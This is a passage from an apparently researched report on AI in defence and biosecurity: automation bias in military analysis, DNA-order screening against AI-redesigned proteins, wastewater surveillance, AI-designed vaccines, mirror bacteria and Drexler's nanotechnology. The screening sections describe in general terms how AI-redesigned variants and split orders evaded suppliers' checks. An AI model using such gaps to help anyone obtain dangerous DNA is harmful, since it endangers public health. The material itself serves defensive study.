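### Automation bias

Whether a bad recommendation does harm depends on the people who receive it. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily, can lead people to act on a false output, as American forces nearly did with the Chinese ship. It can also lead them to overlook a danger because the machine did not flag it. This second mistake is harder to notice afterwards because there may be no report to investigate.

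People can also trust a machine too little, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied both tendencies in an experiment with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, published in 2024 as *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, and some could change their answers after receiving advice from a human or an AI system.

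Participants who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to under-trust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to over-trust it, and the bias levelled off among those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little skill overestimate their ability. Trust also depended on the difficulty of the task, participants' confidence in themselves and how the researchers described the adviser's competence.

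A short training course may make officers trust AI too much, but the experiment does not prove this, because Horowitz and Kahn measured what people already knew and did not assign some of them to a course. The result still suggests that a military should test its staff's judgement after training instead of assuming that any training helps.

The participants were also members of the public, identifying aircraft in a survey with nothing at stake. Officers and intelligence analysts are trained and know that a mistake can kill people, which should make them more careful. But they also work under pressure, and they may use the same tool every day and see it give good answers for months. The case of the Chinese ship shows that training does not always prevent the error, though a single case cannot show how common it is.

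A better test would give working analysts real but old intelligence files, along with AI summaries to which the researchers had added some false claims. One group would see the summaries first and the other the files first. The difference in how many false claims the two groups accepted would measure the bias directly. The inspectors general could gather similar evidence by sampling past AI-assisted reports and checking how many of their claims the original documents supported.

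### Checks that fit the evidence

The most useful check in the Chinese case would have been to trace the claim about the cargo to its source. An AI-assisted report could link each important claim to the exact line of a manifest or intercepted message. Before the report went out, someone other than its writer would have to read the linked passage, because a model can cite a real document that does not support the claim. The links and the label identifying AI's part should stay attached when software rewrites the report or shortens it for a senior officer.

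A second check is to put the same question to an analyst who has not seen the model's answer. For example, the analyst could receive a ship's manifest and be asked what the ship is carrying, which requires them to form their own opinion. If they instead received a report that the cargo is nuclear and were asked whether it looks right, they would start from the model's conclusion. The analyst should also avoid using AI for the task, since different models often make the same mistakes. If the analyst and the model disagree, the report should include both answers.

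For questions of judgement, where no document contains the answer, staff can ask a model the same question several times in different words and show the leader all the replies. Jensen and colleagues recommend that researchers repeat questions in this way, and that they also vary the country and shuffle the options. Wide disagreement among the replies is a warning not to rely on the advice, but agreement is less informative because a model can repeat the same mistake every time.

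Before a military adopts a model, it should test the complete system that officers will use, including its instructions and documents, since these can change the model's behaviour. Payne's results are a good reason to include crises with deadlines. The tests should also measure whether officers make better decisions with the model than without it.

Reading a manifest might take an hour, and finding a second analyst might take another. That delay is reasonable before boarding a ship, but a missile warning would leave no time for either check, so a president should not be given a chatbot's unchecked assessment. The officers could help more by showing the president what the satellites and radars have detected.

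## Screening DNA orders when AI can redesign proteins

A company that makes DNA to order can hold a suspicious order while somebody checks it, so its staff have far more time to decide than officers do during a missile warning. Researchers send the company a genetic sequence, and it builds the molecule and ships it. They use this DNA to study genes and develop medicines, but in 2002 scientists used chemical synthesis to make poliovirus. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the first efforts to prevent misuse to that event. Within a few years, private groups had written software to screen orders.

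### A checkpoint between the computer and the laboratory

AI can design a protein on a computer, but the design is harmless until someone makes the protein. Cells build proteins by following instructions in DNA, so a person with a new design usually needs DNA that encodes it. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) describes this step from digital sequence to physical material as the key point for stopping misuse. Only several hundred DNA suppliers are known, whereas anyone can copy design software.

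Screening begins with software that compares each order with databases of "sequences of concern", stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. The company selling the DNA also checks who the customer is, whether their institution is legitimate and whether the stated purpose is plausible. According to *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology*, orders that match a database entry too closely are reviewed further. A person can then ask the customer for an explanation or refuse the order. The customer check is essential because a vaccine laboratory and an attacker might order the same DNA.

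Companies do not all agree on what counts as a sequence of concern. Laird, Flyangolts and colleagues (2025), in *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset*, ran several screening tools on a test set from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). When their results conflicted, usually only one tool differed from the rest, because its makers defined a sequence of concern differently or because its algorithm worked differently.

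### The 2025 test

Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025), a team led by Microsoft researchers, tested whether screening software would recognise dangerous proteins that AI had redesigned. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, they used freely available design software to create variants of known dangerous proteins. They ran more than 75,000 variants through four commercial screening systems, according to heise online's *Study*. AI was used here to test a defence, much like the systems that searched for software flaws in DARPA's competition.

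The screening tools could not reliably detect the variants and missed thousands of them. The researchers then helped the makers repair their tools. GlobalSpec reports that in a second trial the repaired tools caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences. That figure covers only those of the 75,000 variants that the researchers judged more likely to work like the original proteins.

These variants were computer predictions that nobody made in a laboratory. A protein that is predicted to work may do nothing in a living cell, so some or all of the missed 3% might be harmless. The 3% is also not an attacker's chance of success, because an attacker would not choose a variant at random, would still face the customer check, and would need considerable skill to turn a protein into a weapon.

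A later study took harmless proteins from computer design to laboratory testing. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) argue that its results suggest the design software may not yet be good enough to make a protein that both works and gets past a repaired screening tool. That is reassuring about the software tested, but dangerous proteins might behave differently from the harmless substitutes, and design software is improving.

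In the same 2026 paper, the team tested the four repaired tools on short fragments of about 5,500 dangerous sequences. Two tools performed well without further changes. A third missed too many fragments and the fourth flagged too many harmless ones, but newer versions of both did better. The team used only sequences that at least three of the four tools could already detect at full length. The result is therefore good evidence about fragments of those sequences, but weak evidence about fragments of sequences that fewer tools could detect.

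Wittmann and colleagues conclude that the repaired screening tools work against widely used design software, but they expect this protection to weaken as the software improves. The repair gave researchers time to develop a different kind of screening.

### From matching to predicting function

Most screening software checks whether an order resembles something in a database, whereas function prediction would estimate what the resulting protein could do. When the 2025 study appeared, a scientist commenting for the Science Media Centre said that predicting dangerous proteins that do not yet exist was a significant future challenge.

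In *Beyond sequence similarity*, Abel, Alexanian and colleagues (2026) argue that such prediction is possible because working proteins are rare and must obey the same physical rules. Most must fold into a stable shape, and they must fit the molecules they act on. Even for a simple task such as binding to another molecule, fewer than one sequence in 100 billion may work. These constraints leave patterns that an AI model can learn from known proteins and then look for in new ones.

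A screening company could try to confidently rule out that a protein acts as a particular kind of toxin, without working out everything the protein does. Abel and colleagues propose a small, specialised model for each harmful function. The model would classify the function as ruled out, likely or uncertain, and a person would review the likely and uncertain cases. Abel and colleagues would start with toxins on which scientists already have a lot of data, before attempting the more complicated ways microbes cause disease.

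Function prediction could also reduce false alarms. Current software often flags a harmless gene because it comes from a dangerous organism, and a model that recognised the gene's ordinary function could clear it.

Some existing tools include elements of function prediction, but Wittmann and colleagues found no full system ready for use in 2026. Specialists have yet to agree which functions should trigger a review. Most laboratory data come from natural proteins and their close relatives, so nobody knows how often a model would be wrong about a very unusual design. Biologists can at least run experiments, whereas developers of missile-warning software cannot stage a mass attack. However, testing dangerous proteins is risky, and harmless substitutes provide only indirect evidence. Short pieces of DNA are even harder to assess because they may contain too little information to show what the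 finished protein would do.

NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes a different approach that Google DeepMind has tried. SynthID Bio, a proof of concept, adds a hidden watermark to AI-designed proteins without impairing their function. A supplier that found the watermark would know where the design came from. But an order without a watermark could still be dangerous, since an attacker could use design software that doesn't add one.

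### The price of a false alarm

Each flagged order takes up an expert's time and delays a customer who is probably honest. As with missile warnings, harmful cases are so rare that even accurate software produces mostly false alarms.

Suppose a supplier receives 100,000 orders a year and one of them is dangerous. Its software catches 97% of dangerous orders, as the repaired tools did in their second trial, and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. All the figures in this example except the 97% are invented. The supplier would get about 1,000 false alarms a year for one dangerous order. Reviewing them at two hours each would take 2,000 hours, roughly a full-time job.

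Now suppose the software's makers could raise the detection rate to 99%, but only by flagging 3% of harmless orders. The supplier would need two more reviewers and would catch one extra dangerous order every 50 years. The extra reviewers might still be worth paying for, since a single pandemic could kill millions of people, but they might prevent more harm by checking customers instead.

Function prediction could increase false alarms if developers added one specialised model after another. If each of 20 models wrongly flagged 0.5% of harmless orders, independently of the others, together they would flag about 9.5% (1 − 0.995^20 ≈ 0.095). The supplier would then have about 9,500 false alarms a year. To address this, Abel and colleagues suggest combining several models' predictions into one profile of a protein instead of using each prediction to trigger a separate alarm.

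Good customer records are a cheaper way to reduce the work of checking false alarms. If 900 of the original 1,000 false alarms came from laboratories the supplier already knew, and staff could clear each of those in five minutes, the yearly work would fall from 2,000 hours to 275. But an order from a malicious employee at one of these laboratories would also get only the five-minute check.

Suppliers that screen carefully pay these costs, while their competitors can avoid them and offer lower prices and faster delivery. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*, call this a free-rider problem. Free software helps with part of this problem. Baum, Berlips and colleagues (2026), in *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*, describe SecureDNA, an automated system that is free for suppliers and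 keeps their customers' designs private. They hope it will make governments more willing to regulate, though they too expect advances in protein design to gradually undermine screening.

### Who may see the data

Wittmann and colleagues consider the data from their 2026 test a potential information hazard (information that could help somebody do harm) and did not publish it. The files contain the fragments and a record of which ones each tool flagged. Researchers who want the files must apply to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) in Geneva.

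Abel and colleagues propose similar, tiered controls on the data and models for function prediction. Developers would work with the most sensitive data under secure conditions, and trusted suppliers and toolmakers would receive only the finished models. Everyone else could submit sequences to an online service and get a result. A supplier could then screen for a toxin without seeing the list of variants used to train the model.

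One objection is that outside scientists cannot easily check the published results. Independent checks matter here because some of the 2026 paper's authors work for companies that sell DNA or screening software, and IBBIS, which handles requests for the data, is one of the institutions behind the paper. A gatekeeper might also reject a small company in a country it knows little about, or take months to answer. And because the design software is freely available, secrecy might hinder honest developers more than a skilled attacker.

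The last objection is the weakest, because someone could learn from the restricted files, but not from design software, which sequences a commercial tool has missed. A better reason for concern is that the results are hard to check, but a public body with nothing to sell could obtain the data, repeat the tests and publish only the detection and false-alarm rates.

### Suppliers, machines and split orders

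Better detection does not help when suppliers do not screen their orders. IBBIS knows of more than 700 suppliers worldwide, and Zakaria and colleagues report that only 69 have screening procedures that outsiders can identify. Some of the remaining suppliers, roughly 90% of the total, may screen without saying so. But researchers interviewed in 15 African countries described little or no screening by the suppliers they used.

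*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out goals for 2030 for the biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio. More than 80% of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and 90% should correctly identify sequences of concern in realistic tests. Attackers should also be unable to tell which suppliers might let an order through. This last goal conflicts with publishing a list of approved suppliers, which helps honest buyers but also lets attackers see who is not on it.

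Benchtop synthesis machines create a second gap. They make DNA in the customer's laboratory, so no supplier sees the order. Manufacturers can build screening into new machines, but the machines then need up-to-date databases and protection against tampering by their owners.

A customer might also split an order among several companies, none of which would see all of it. Zakaria and colleagues cite a test in which a fictitious organisation with no laboratory ordered fragments of a dangerous virus's genome. Thirty-six of 38 suppliers shipped them, including 12 of the 13 that belonged to the industry's screening consortium. A careful check of the customer could have stopped these orders even if the software had cleared every fragment.

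Researchers are in the early stages of developing software that looks for suspicious combinations across orders. It would need information from competing companies to be fully effective, but their customers expect them to keep designs secret. Screening methods that keep orders private, such as SecureDNA's, might make sharing this information easier.

### The rules in late 2026

The United States issued voluntary screening guidance in 2010, and in 2024 it published a framework that tied screening to federal research funding but relied mainly on suppliers to certify their own compliance. On 5 November 2026 the White House replaced the framework with a stricter policy. According to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, researchers with federal life-science funding will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from suppliers on a government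 list. These suppliers must check their customers, send every order of 50 or more DNA letters to a screener that NIST has verified, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) reports in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees* (NTI, 2026) that NIST will test screening tools and suppliers by attacking them. These tests should provide some of the independent checking that the published studies lack. Under the policy, new benchtop machines must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be barred from new funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

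Its main weakness is that it does not bind privately funded buyers. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that a quarter of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. Suppliers that serve both federally and privately funded buyers may decide to screen everyone, but those with only privately funded buyers have little reason to. Bills in both houses of Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could close this gap, and NTI wants Congress to combine them into one law. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined leaders of American DNA manufacturers in calling for mandatory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

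Biosecurity specialists quoted in Wang (2026), *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, welcomed the November policy but pointed out other weaknesses. Kevin Esvelt of MIT warned that people could still split orders among suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that the rules for benchtop machines do not cover the many already in use. The government encourages manufacturers to buy these back or offer trade-ins, but does not require them to. Drew Endy of Stanford University doubted that NIST would get enough money for all the work it must do in a short time.

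The European Union has no binding screening rule yet. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would go further than the American policy by covering every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU, whoever its customers are. Benchtop machines would need built-in screening, and companies that broke the rules could face penalties of up to 5% of their annual global revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect the EU to adopt the law in 2027.

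Britain's guidance, published in October 2024, covers orders, customers and benchtop machines but is voluntary. In August 2026 the government was planning tighter controls on the use of AI in gene synthesis, according to *Britain perketat kawalan AI elak senjata biologi* (2026), a report in the Singaporean newspaper Berita Harian.

National rules can influence suppliers abroad. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that American customers buy 30% to 40% of the synthetic DNA sold worldwide, so foreign companies have a strong reason to meet American standards. That influence will be weaker while the rules apply only to buyers with federal funding.

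Even universal screening would not stop every engineered pathogen. Gronvall points out that scientists can alter DNA in many ways without ordering a new sequence, and therefore wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help against natural pandemics.

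## Detecting outbreaks and designing vaccines and drugs with AI

If a dangerous pathogen gets past DNA screening or arises naturally, people can still limit the harm by noticing it early, slowing its spread and making a vaccine or drug. AI already speeds up parts of this work, but mostly not the slowest parts.

### Reading everything in the sewage

Most virus tests are designed to detect a particular virus. A PCR test, for example, uses short probes that stick only to the genome of a pathogen chosen in advance, so it often misses a new one. Metagenomic sequencing doesn't require anyone to choose a pathogen first. Grimm's *Scaling Pathogen Detection with Metagenomics* explains how a laboratory breaks all the DNA and RNA in a sample into short fragments and reads the sequence of each. Software then compares these sequences, called reads, with databases to work out which organisms they came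 from. Reads that match nothing in the databases could come from a new pathogen.

Infected people shed traces of many viruses into the sewers, so one sample can cover a whole city, but the traces are extremely dilute. To estimate how dilute, the Nucleic Acid Observatory, an American research group now called SecureBio Detection, combined data from four wastewater studies with records of how many people were ill at the time (Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues, *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses*). In a week when 1% of the population caught COVID-19, between one sequencing read in 4 million and one in 2.6 billion would come from the virus, depending on the study. Differences between sewers and between laboratory methods probably explain much of that range.

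They then estimated the yearly cost of monitoring one site well enough to collect 100 reads of a new virus before a given share of people had caught it:

| Type of virus | Before 1% infected | Before 0.01% infected |
|---|---|---|
| Like norovirus | $52,000 to $141,000 | $141,000 to $5.9 million |
| Like SARS-CoV-2 | $144,000 to $11.8 million | $2 million to over $1 billion |
| Like SARS-CoV-2, with enrichment | $69,000 to $101,000 | $69,000 to $287,000 |

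Norovirus is cheaper to find because it spreads through faeces. Enrichment means using probes to capture about 40 known respiratory viruses before sequencing. It cuts the cost enormously but may make the test worse at finding an unexpected virus, so the bottom row is a poor guide to the cost of detecting an unknown pathogen.

Influenza is harder still to detect early. *Scaling the NAO's Stealth Pathogen Early-Warning System* estimates that it would take three of the largest sequencing runs every week to flag a virus that sheds like influenza A before it had infected about 2% of the people whose sewage the NAO monitors. If the outbreak began elsewhere, many more people could already have the virus by then.

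Nose swabs contain much more of a respiratory virus than wastewater does. Grimm and Bradshaw (2024), in *Investigating the Sensitivity of Pooled Swab Sampling for Pathogen Early Detection*, estimated that a pool of 100 swabs would typically be 20 times as sensitive per read as wastewater, and a pool of 400 would be about 485 times as sensitive. Those figures assume that 1% of people catch the virus each week. If only one person in 1,000 were infected, about two-thirds of 400-swab pools would contain no infected person (0.999^400 ≈ 0.67), and sequencing those pools more deeply would not reveal the virus.

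For a national system, Grimm proposes spending up to $100 million a year. About $44 million would go on swabbing travellers at 20 American airports, which simulations suggest would reveal a new respiratory virus before 0.015% of air travellers had caught it. Another $10 million would pay for testing aircraft wastewater at six airports, which simulations suggest would detect the virus before 0.04% of air travellers had caught it. The group's original proposal, *A Global Nucleic Acid Observatory for Biodefense and Planetary Health* (2021), estimated that sequencing wastewater at all 328 American ports of entry would cost about $326 million a year. But federal support for genomic surveillance fell to about $155 million in the 2026 budget year, and the request for 2027 is only $70 million, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026).

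### Sorting the reads, and the cost of delay

AI helps most with sorting the reads. One of the Observatory's programs looks for reads in which one part matches a known virus and the rest does not, a possible sign of genetic engineering. By July 2025 it had processed 892 billion pairs of reads and flagged 413 groups for a person to examine (Nucleic Acid Observatory, *NAO Updates, July 2025*, 2025). As the volume grew, reviewers risked getting more flags than they could handle. SecureBio now gives the flags first to language models, along with a database search tool and written criteria. The models handle the clear-cut cases, which has cut the human workload by about 80% (SecureBio, 2026).

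This arrangement has the same weakness as software that discards doubtful missile tracks, because nobody looks at a flag that the model has wrongly dismissed. Here, though, the team has time to re-examine a random sample of dismissed flags, or to add artificial sequences to the data and count how many the system misses. SecureBio plans to attack its own system to find gaps.

Grimm expects AI to take on more of the analysis. If a read matched no known pathogen, a protein-folding model could predict the shape of the protein it encodes. If that shape closely resembled the protein that influenza viruses use to enter cells, that would be a reason to call a person urgently.

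An outbreak detection system's speed matters as much as its sensitivity. In the cost model in *NAO Cost Estimate* (Rice, 2024), the amount of sequencing needed to catch an outbreak at a given size is proportional to e^(rt), where r is the epidemic's growth rate and t is the delay between taking a sample and getting the result. If infections double every three days, each extra three days of delay doubles the sequencing needed. Cutting the delay from fourteen days to three would therefore reduce the sequencing needed by a factor of almost 13 (2^(11/3) ≈ 12.7).

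SecureBio hopes to use a $17.2 million grant from the OpenAI Foundation to shorten the time between collecting a sample and issuing a warning. Most of the gain would come from faster transport, laboratory automation and better use of computers, not from new research. In its fastest case so far, the group's network of laboratories took seven days, from a wastewater sample on 9 March 2026 to a warning about measles on 16 March.

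In another case, the network detected a single person with measles among more than a million people, but SecureBio acknowledges that it does not know how many measles cases the network has missed. According to ASHE, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that wastewater surveillance had failed to detect a type of measles responsible for 5% to 10% of American cases in 2025. Officials have since issued a laboratory procedure that detects it better.

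Somebody also has to act on an alert. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Why Metagenomic Surveillance Requires Investment in Decision-making Support, Not Just Technology* (2026) warns that past efforts concentrated on alerts and neglected the response. A health department that learned of a few unfamiliar genetic fragments in a city's sewage would be unlikely to close the airport, but it could quickly commission a PCR test for the new sequence and try it on hospital patients. This would cost little if the alarm were false. Officials could respond faster if they agreed on such steps beforehand.

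### Ninety-two nanobodies

Laboratory tests have shown that AI can design proteins that bind to a virus. In *The Virtual Lab of AI agents designs new SARS-CoV-2 nanobodies*, Swanson, Wu and colleagues (2025) used language-model agents to design nanobodies, small proteins that work like antibodies. One agent set the agenda, others contributed expertise in subjects such as immunology, and another acted as a critic and looked for mistakes.

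*Virtual lab of artificial intelligence agents accelerating nanobody design against SARS-CoV-2 variants* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI agents chose to modify four known nanobodies instead of designing new ones from scratch. The agents combined three programs. The first estimated which mutations were biologically plausible, the second predicted how the altered nanobody would fit against the virus, and the third estimated how tightly it would bind. This method produced 92 designs within a few days.

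People wrote about 1% of the project's text, mostly high-level guidance, and did all the physical work. John Pak's laboratory at Biohub, a research institute in San Francisco, made and tested the nanobodies. Two gained a useful new ability. One bound to JN.1 and KP.3, both recent variants of the virus. The other bound to JN.1, which the nanobody it came from could not do. Both also bound to the original strain.

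Accounts differ on the other 90 designs. Kim and colleagues write that bacteria produced more than 90% of the designs as soluble proteins, which shows only that the mutations had not ruined them. IndiaAI's *Stanford researchers create virtual lab with AI scientists to automate scientific discovery* reports that more than 90% bound to the original virus. That would not be very surprising, since the agents started from nanobodies that already bound to it.

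Two successes out of 92 is a good result when a laboratory can test all the designs at once. But binding to a virus doesn't always stop it from infecting cells, and Kim and colleagues point out that nobody had yet tested whether the two nanobodies neutralised the virus, how long they would last in the body or whether they were safe. Scientists had also studied this virus more intensively than almost any other, and for a new pathogen there might be no known nanobody to modify. The Institute for Protein Design's *Teaching AI to build antibodies from scratch* describes AI that designs antibodies from scratch, which could eventually remove that limitation.

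### A computer-designed vaccine in people

In June 2026, British researchers published the first human trial of a vaccine whose active component came entirely from computer simulations. The vaccine, pEVAC-PS, targets the sarbecoviruses, the group that includes the viruses behind SARS and COVID-19. According to the University of Southampton's *Southampton helps trial new universal vaccine technology* (2026), the team collected all available genetic sequences for the group and used machine learning to design a single antigen, the part of a vaccine that provokes an immune response. The antigen combines features common to the whole group, and the researchers hope it will protect people against members that have not yet emerged.

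The trial tested the vaccine in 39 healthy volunteers and found no significant side effects, according to Cambridge Enterprise's *A new era of universal vaccine design*. Volunteers produced antibodies that recognised several kinds of sarbecovirus, though a quote in pharmaphorum's *First human trial backs AI-designed 'universal' vaccine* describes the results as "modest but variable". Everyone in the trial had already received a COVID-19 vaccine, which makes it harder to tell how much of the response was new.

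This is encouraging evidence about safety, but the trial did not measure whether the vaccine prevented disease. A trial of 39 people can also reveal only common problems. Even if none of them has a serious reaction, the true rate could be as high as about 7% (0.93^39 ≈ 0.06). The next step is a larger trial.

A broad vaccine would be most valuable if it were ready before an outbreak. Gavi's *World's first AI‑designed vaccine explained* notes that existing Ebola vaccines do not work against the Bundibugyo strain, which caused a recent outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda. Researchers had to start work on a new vaccine while people were already falling ill. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccines against epidemic diseases, has supported AI-designed antigens for H5N1 bird flu so that developers can start with antigens that are already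 available. CEPI's *Getting ahead of pandemic threats with better, faster, AI vaccine design* describes these antigens as more stable and more effective than earlier ones.

### A vaccine in 100 days

CEPI wants the world to be able to produce a vaccine within 100 days of identifying a pandemic threat. For COVID-19, Devex counts 326 days between the sequencing of the virus and the first emergency authorisation of a vaccine. The 100 days don't include the time it takes to detect and characterise the pathogen, as Lucera (2026) stresses in *From pandemic to preparedness*, an interview with CEPI's director of strategy.

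The first step in developing a vaccine is designing the antigen, and AI is clearly useful for this. It can save little time when the virus is of a familiar type, because the step is already short. Moderna settled on the design of its COVID-19 vaccine within two days of seeing the virus's sequence. AI could save much more time with a virus from a little-studied family, or by producing a better antigen that needed fewer rounds of testing.

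Next, a factory has to make enough vaccine to test. Growing the material in a bioreactor can take up to two weeks, according to Gavi's *From coffee pods to moths*. The PDA Letter mentions unpublished improvements that could cut the manufacturing time for one established type of vaccine to 45 days, almost half of the 100 days. AI might help engineers choose better growing conditions, but the cells still need time to grow.

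The immune system limits how fast animal tests and human trials can run. An animal or a volunteer usually takes weeks to develop a full response, and some people need a second dose. AI can pick the candidates most likely to succeed and prepare the paperwork. *Accelerating outbreak clinical trials* (Wairimu, 2026) describes a project in which CEPI and the health organisation PATH assessed AI for drafting trial protocols. Using AI this way could remove delays before a trial starts, but researchers must still recruit volunteers and watch them for side effects. To be 95% confident that a harmful reaction affects fewer than one person in 10,000, they would need to monitor about 30,000 people and see no cases.

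The last stage is making and delivering doses for everyone else. Samsung Biologics, a CEPI partner, could supply up to 50 million doses in a future pandemic, according to Pharma Manufacturing's *AI seen as key to success of CEPI’s regional vaccine manufacturing strategy*. At one dose each, that would cover about 0.6% of the world's population. Software can plan deliveries, but vaccination also requires refrigerators, nurses and public trust.

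CEPI can therefore save the most time by doing more of the work before an outbreak. If developers have already tested a vaccine against a related virus, and regulators know the manufacturing process, a new version needs fewer tests. AI can help a great deal with this preparation, and people have years to check the results.

### What a week is worth

In early 2020, COVID-19 infections doubled about every three days where nothing slowed their spread. At that rate, infections grow about fivefold in a week (2^(7/3) ≈ 5), so a city that could respond at 2,000 infections would have 10,000 if it waited another week. With a doubling time of six days, infections would grow only 2.2-fold in that week.

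Even a vaccine developed in 100 days could arrive too late to contain a fast-spreading virus. If infections doubled every three days, they would double 33 times in 100 days, enough to grow from one person to more than eight billion. Real epidemics slow down long before that, as people stay at home and survivors become immune, but a fast virus could still infect a large part of the world before the first dose was ready. If other measures stretched the doubling time to ten days, 1,000 infections would grow to about a million in 100 days. That would be a disaster, but most people would still be uninfected when the vaccine arrived.

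### Defences that work on any pathogen

Masks, air filters and germicidal light can slow the spread of an airborne disease before anybody knows what is causing it. An N95 respirator must filter out at least 95% of the particles in a standard test, and it can filter particles whatever virus they carry. Air leaks around a badly fitting mask, so the wearer gets less protection than the filter could provide.

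Filters and ventilation protect a whole room. If fresh air replaces the air in a classroom twice an hour, adding portable filters that clean as much air as six more replacements an hour cuts the amount of virus hanging in the air to about a quarter (2/8). Germicidal ultraviolet light disinfects air by damaging the genetic material of microbes. Hospitals have used it against tuberculosis for decades, with conventional lamps mounted high on the wall because their light can hurt eyes and skin. Newer lamps use a shorter wavelength, called far-UVC, that penetrates living tissue much less, but these lamps produce ozone, which engineers have to control.

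Unlike warning systems and vaccines, these measures can be tested fully before a pandemic, by releasing harmless particles or microbes in a room and measuring how quickly they disappear. An attacker who redesigns a protein does not make a particle much better at passing through a filter. A permanently installed filter also works during the weeks before anyone detects an outbreak, and it cannot raise a false alarm.

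Filters do little to stop infection between two people talking face to face, and none of these measures stops a disease that spreads through food or mosquito bites. Equipping millions of buildings would be expensive, and respirators help only if people have them and wear them. AI can play a minor role, such as working out where to place lamps and filters in a building. A government worried about engineered pathogens should probably buy respirators and filters before it buys more advanced AI.

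### Mirror bacteria

Some scientists think nobody should make mirror bacteria because they would be so hard to defend against. Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth builds its proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has created, would use the opposite forms throughout.

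In February 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest exciting research for the US National Science Foundation to fund, and mirror bacteria emerged as a leading candidate, according to *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*. But in December 2024, an international group of scientists warned in *Science* against making them. The group thought the ability to make them was at least a decade away, according to JCVI's *Researchers call for global discussion about possible risks from “mirror bacteria”* (2024).

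The group's argument is based on molecular shape. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, and many antibiotics work by fitting a particular molecule in a bacterium. The viruses and other microbes that keep natural bacteria in check also depend on shape. A mirror bacterium might escape all of these, infect people, animals and plants, and persist in soil and water. In its statement in JCVI's *Risks of mirror bacteria*, the group says it could think of "no biocontainment strategy that would offset these risks".

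By symmetry, the mirror image of an ordinary antibiotic should work against a mirror bacterium, and AI might help chemists find one that is safe for people. Doctors could then treat patients, but nobody could keep treating every wild animal and plant. Surveillance might also miss mirror bacteria, because sequencing machines rely on enzymes that fit natural DNA.

Critics think the warning went too far. One of them, Dr. Perrin, thinks it said too little about how the immune system might respond, how complicated it is for a microbe to cause disease, and how many existing drugs might help, according to the American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025). Another objection is that mirror bacteria would starve, because most of the food around them would have the wrong handedness. That would slow many of them down, but some simple nutrients are identical to their mirror images, and a bacterium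 that could live on those would not face the same limit.

Releasing a mirror bacterium to settle the dispute would be too dangerous, because one that established itself in the wild might be impossible to remove. Restraint makes sense even if the worst predictions are unlikely, because the harm could be permanent and stopping now would sacrifice fairly little. The 2024 group wants research on individual mirror molecules to continue, since some could make long-lasting drugs.

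Later discussions have mostly moved towards caution. After a February 2025 meeting at Asilomar, California, Think Global Health published an assessment that, as far as its contributors knew, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped. Gizmodo's *Scientists Gather to Confront the Doomsday Risks of Mirror Life* reports that scientists at another meeting still disagreed about whether to abandon the goal or allow work under restrictions. In February 2026 the World Health Organization called for clear red lines around self-replicating mirror organisms, according to ECOticias' *Scientists warn about synthetic bacteria that could threaten life* (2026). BBC Science Focus reports that the following month the United Nations' scientific advisory board warned that the ability to make mirror life was growing, because laboratories had already built several of its parts.

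It is difficult to decide where policy should draw the line, because the same parts can be used to develop drugs or to try to build a mirror cell. Slides from a National Academies workshop suggest monitoring who buys short strands of mirror DNA and RNA, much as suppliers already check orders for ordinary DNA and RNA, and preventing anyone from assembling a whole mirror genome.

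## Nanotechnology: Drexler's active shields and automated engineering

Self-replicating nanomachines are still hypothetical, so there is no record of attacks or false alarms by which to judge the defence K. Eric Drexler proposed in 1986. The proposal is worth examining because it gave AI such a large job. Drexler hoped that fast design systems could work out, perhaps within a year, how to protect the Earth from every weapon of this kind that physics allows.

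### Building with molecules

In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler says that ordinary manufacturing handles atoms in bulk. Even a transistor on a computer chip of the time held trillions of them. He expected engineers to develop "assemblers", molecular machines that would build objects to an exact plan by bringing reactive molecules together at chosen points. His evidence that this was possible was the ribosome, the part of a living cell that builds proteins from instructions in RNA. Engineers would first design new proteins, then use those to make crude tools, and use the tools to make assemblers that worked with tougher materials such as diamond.

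An assembler that could build almost anything could also build another assembler. Twenty doublings would turn one machine into about a million, which would make goods very cheap but could also be disastrous. Drexler warned that tough artificial "bacteria" might spread on the wind and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days", a danger that became known as the grey goo problem.

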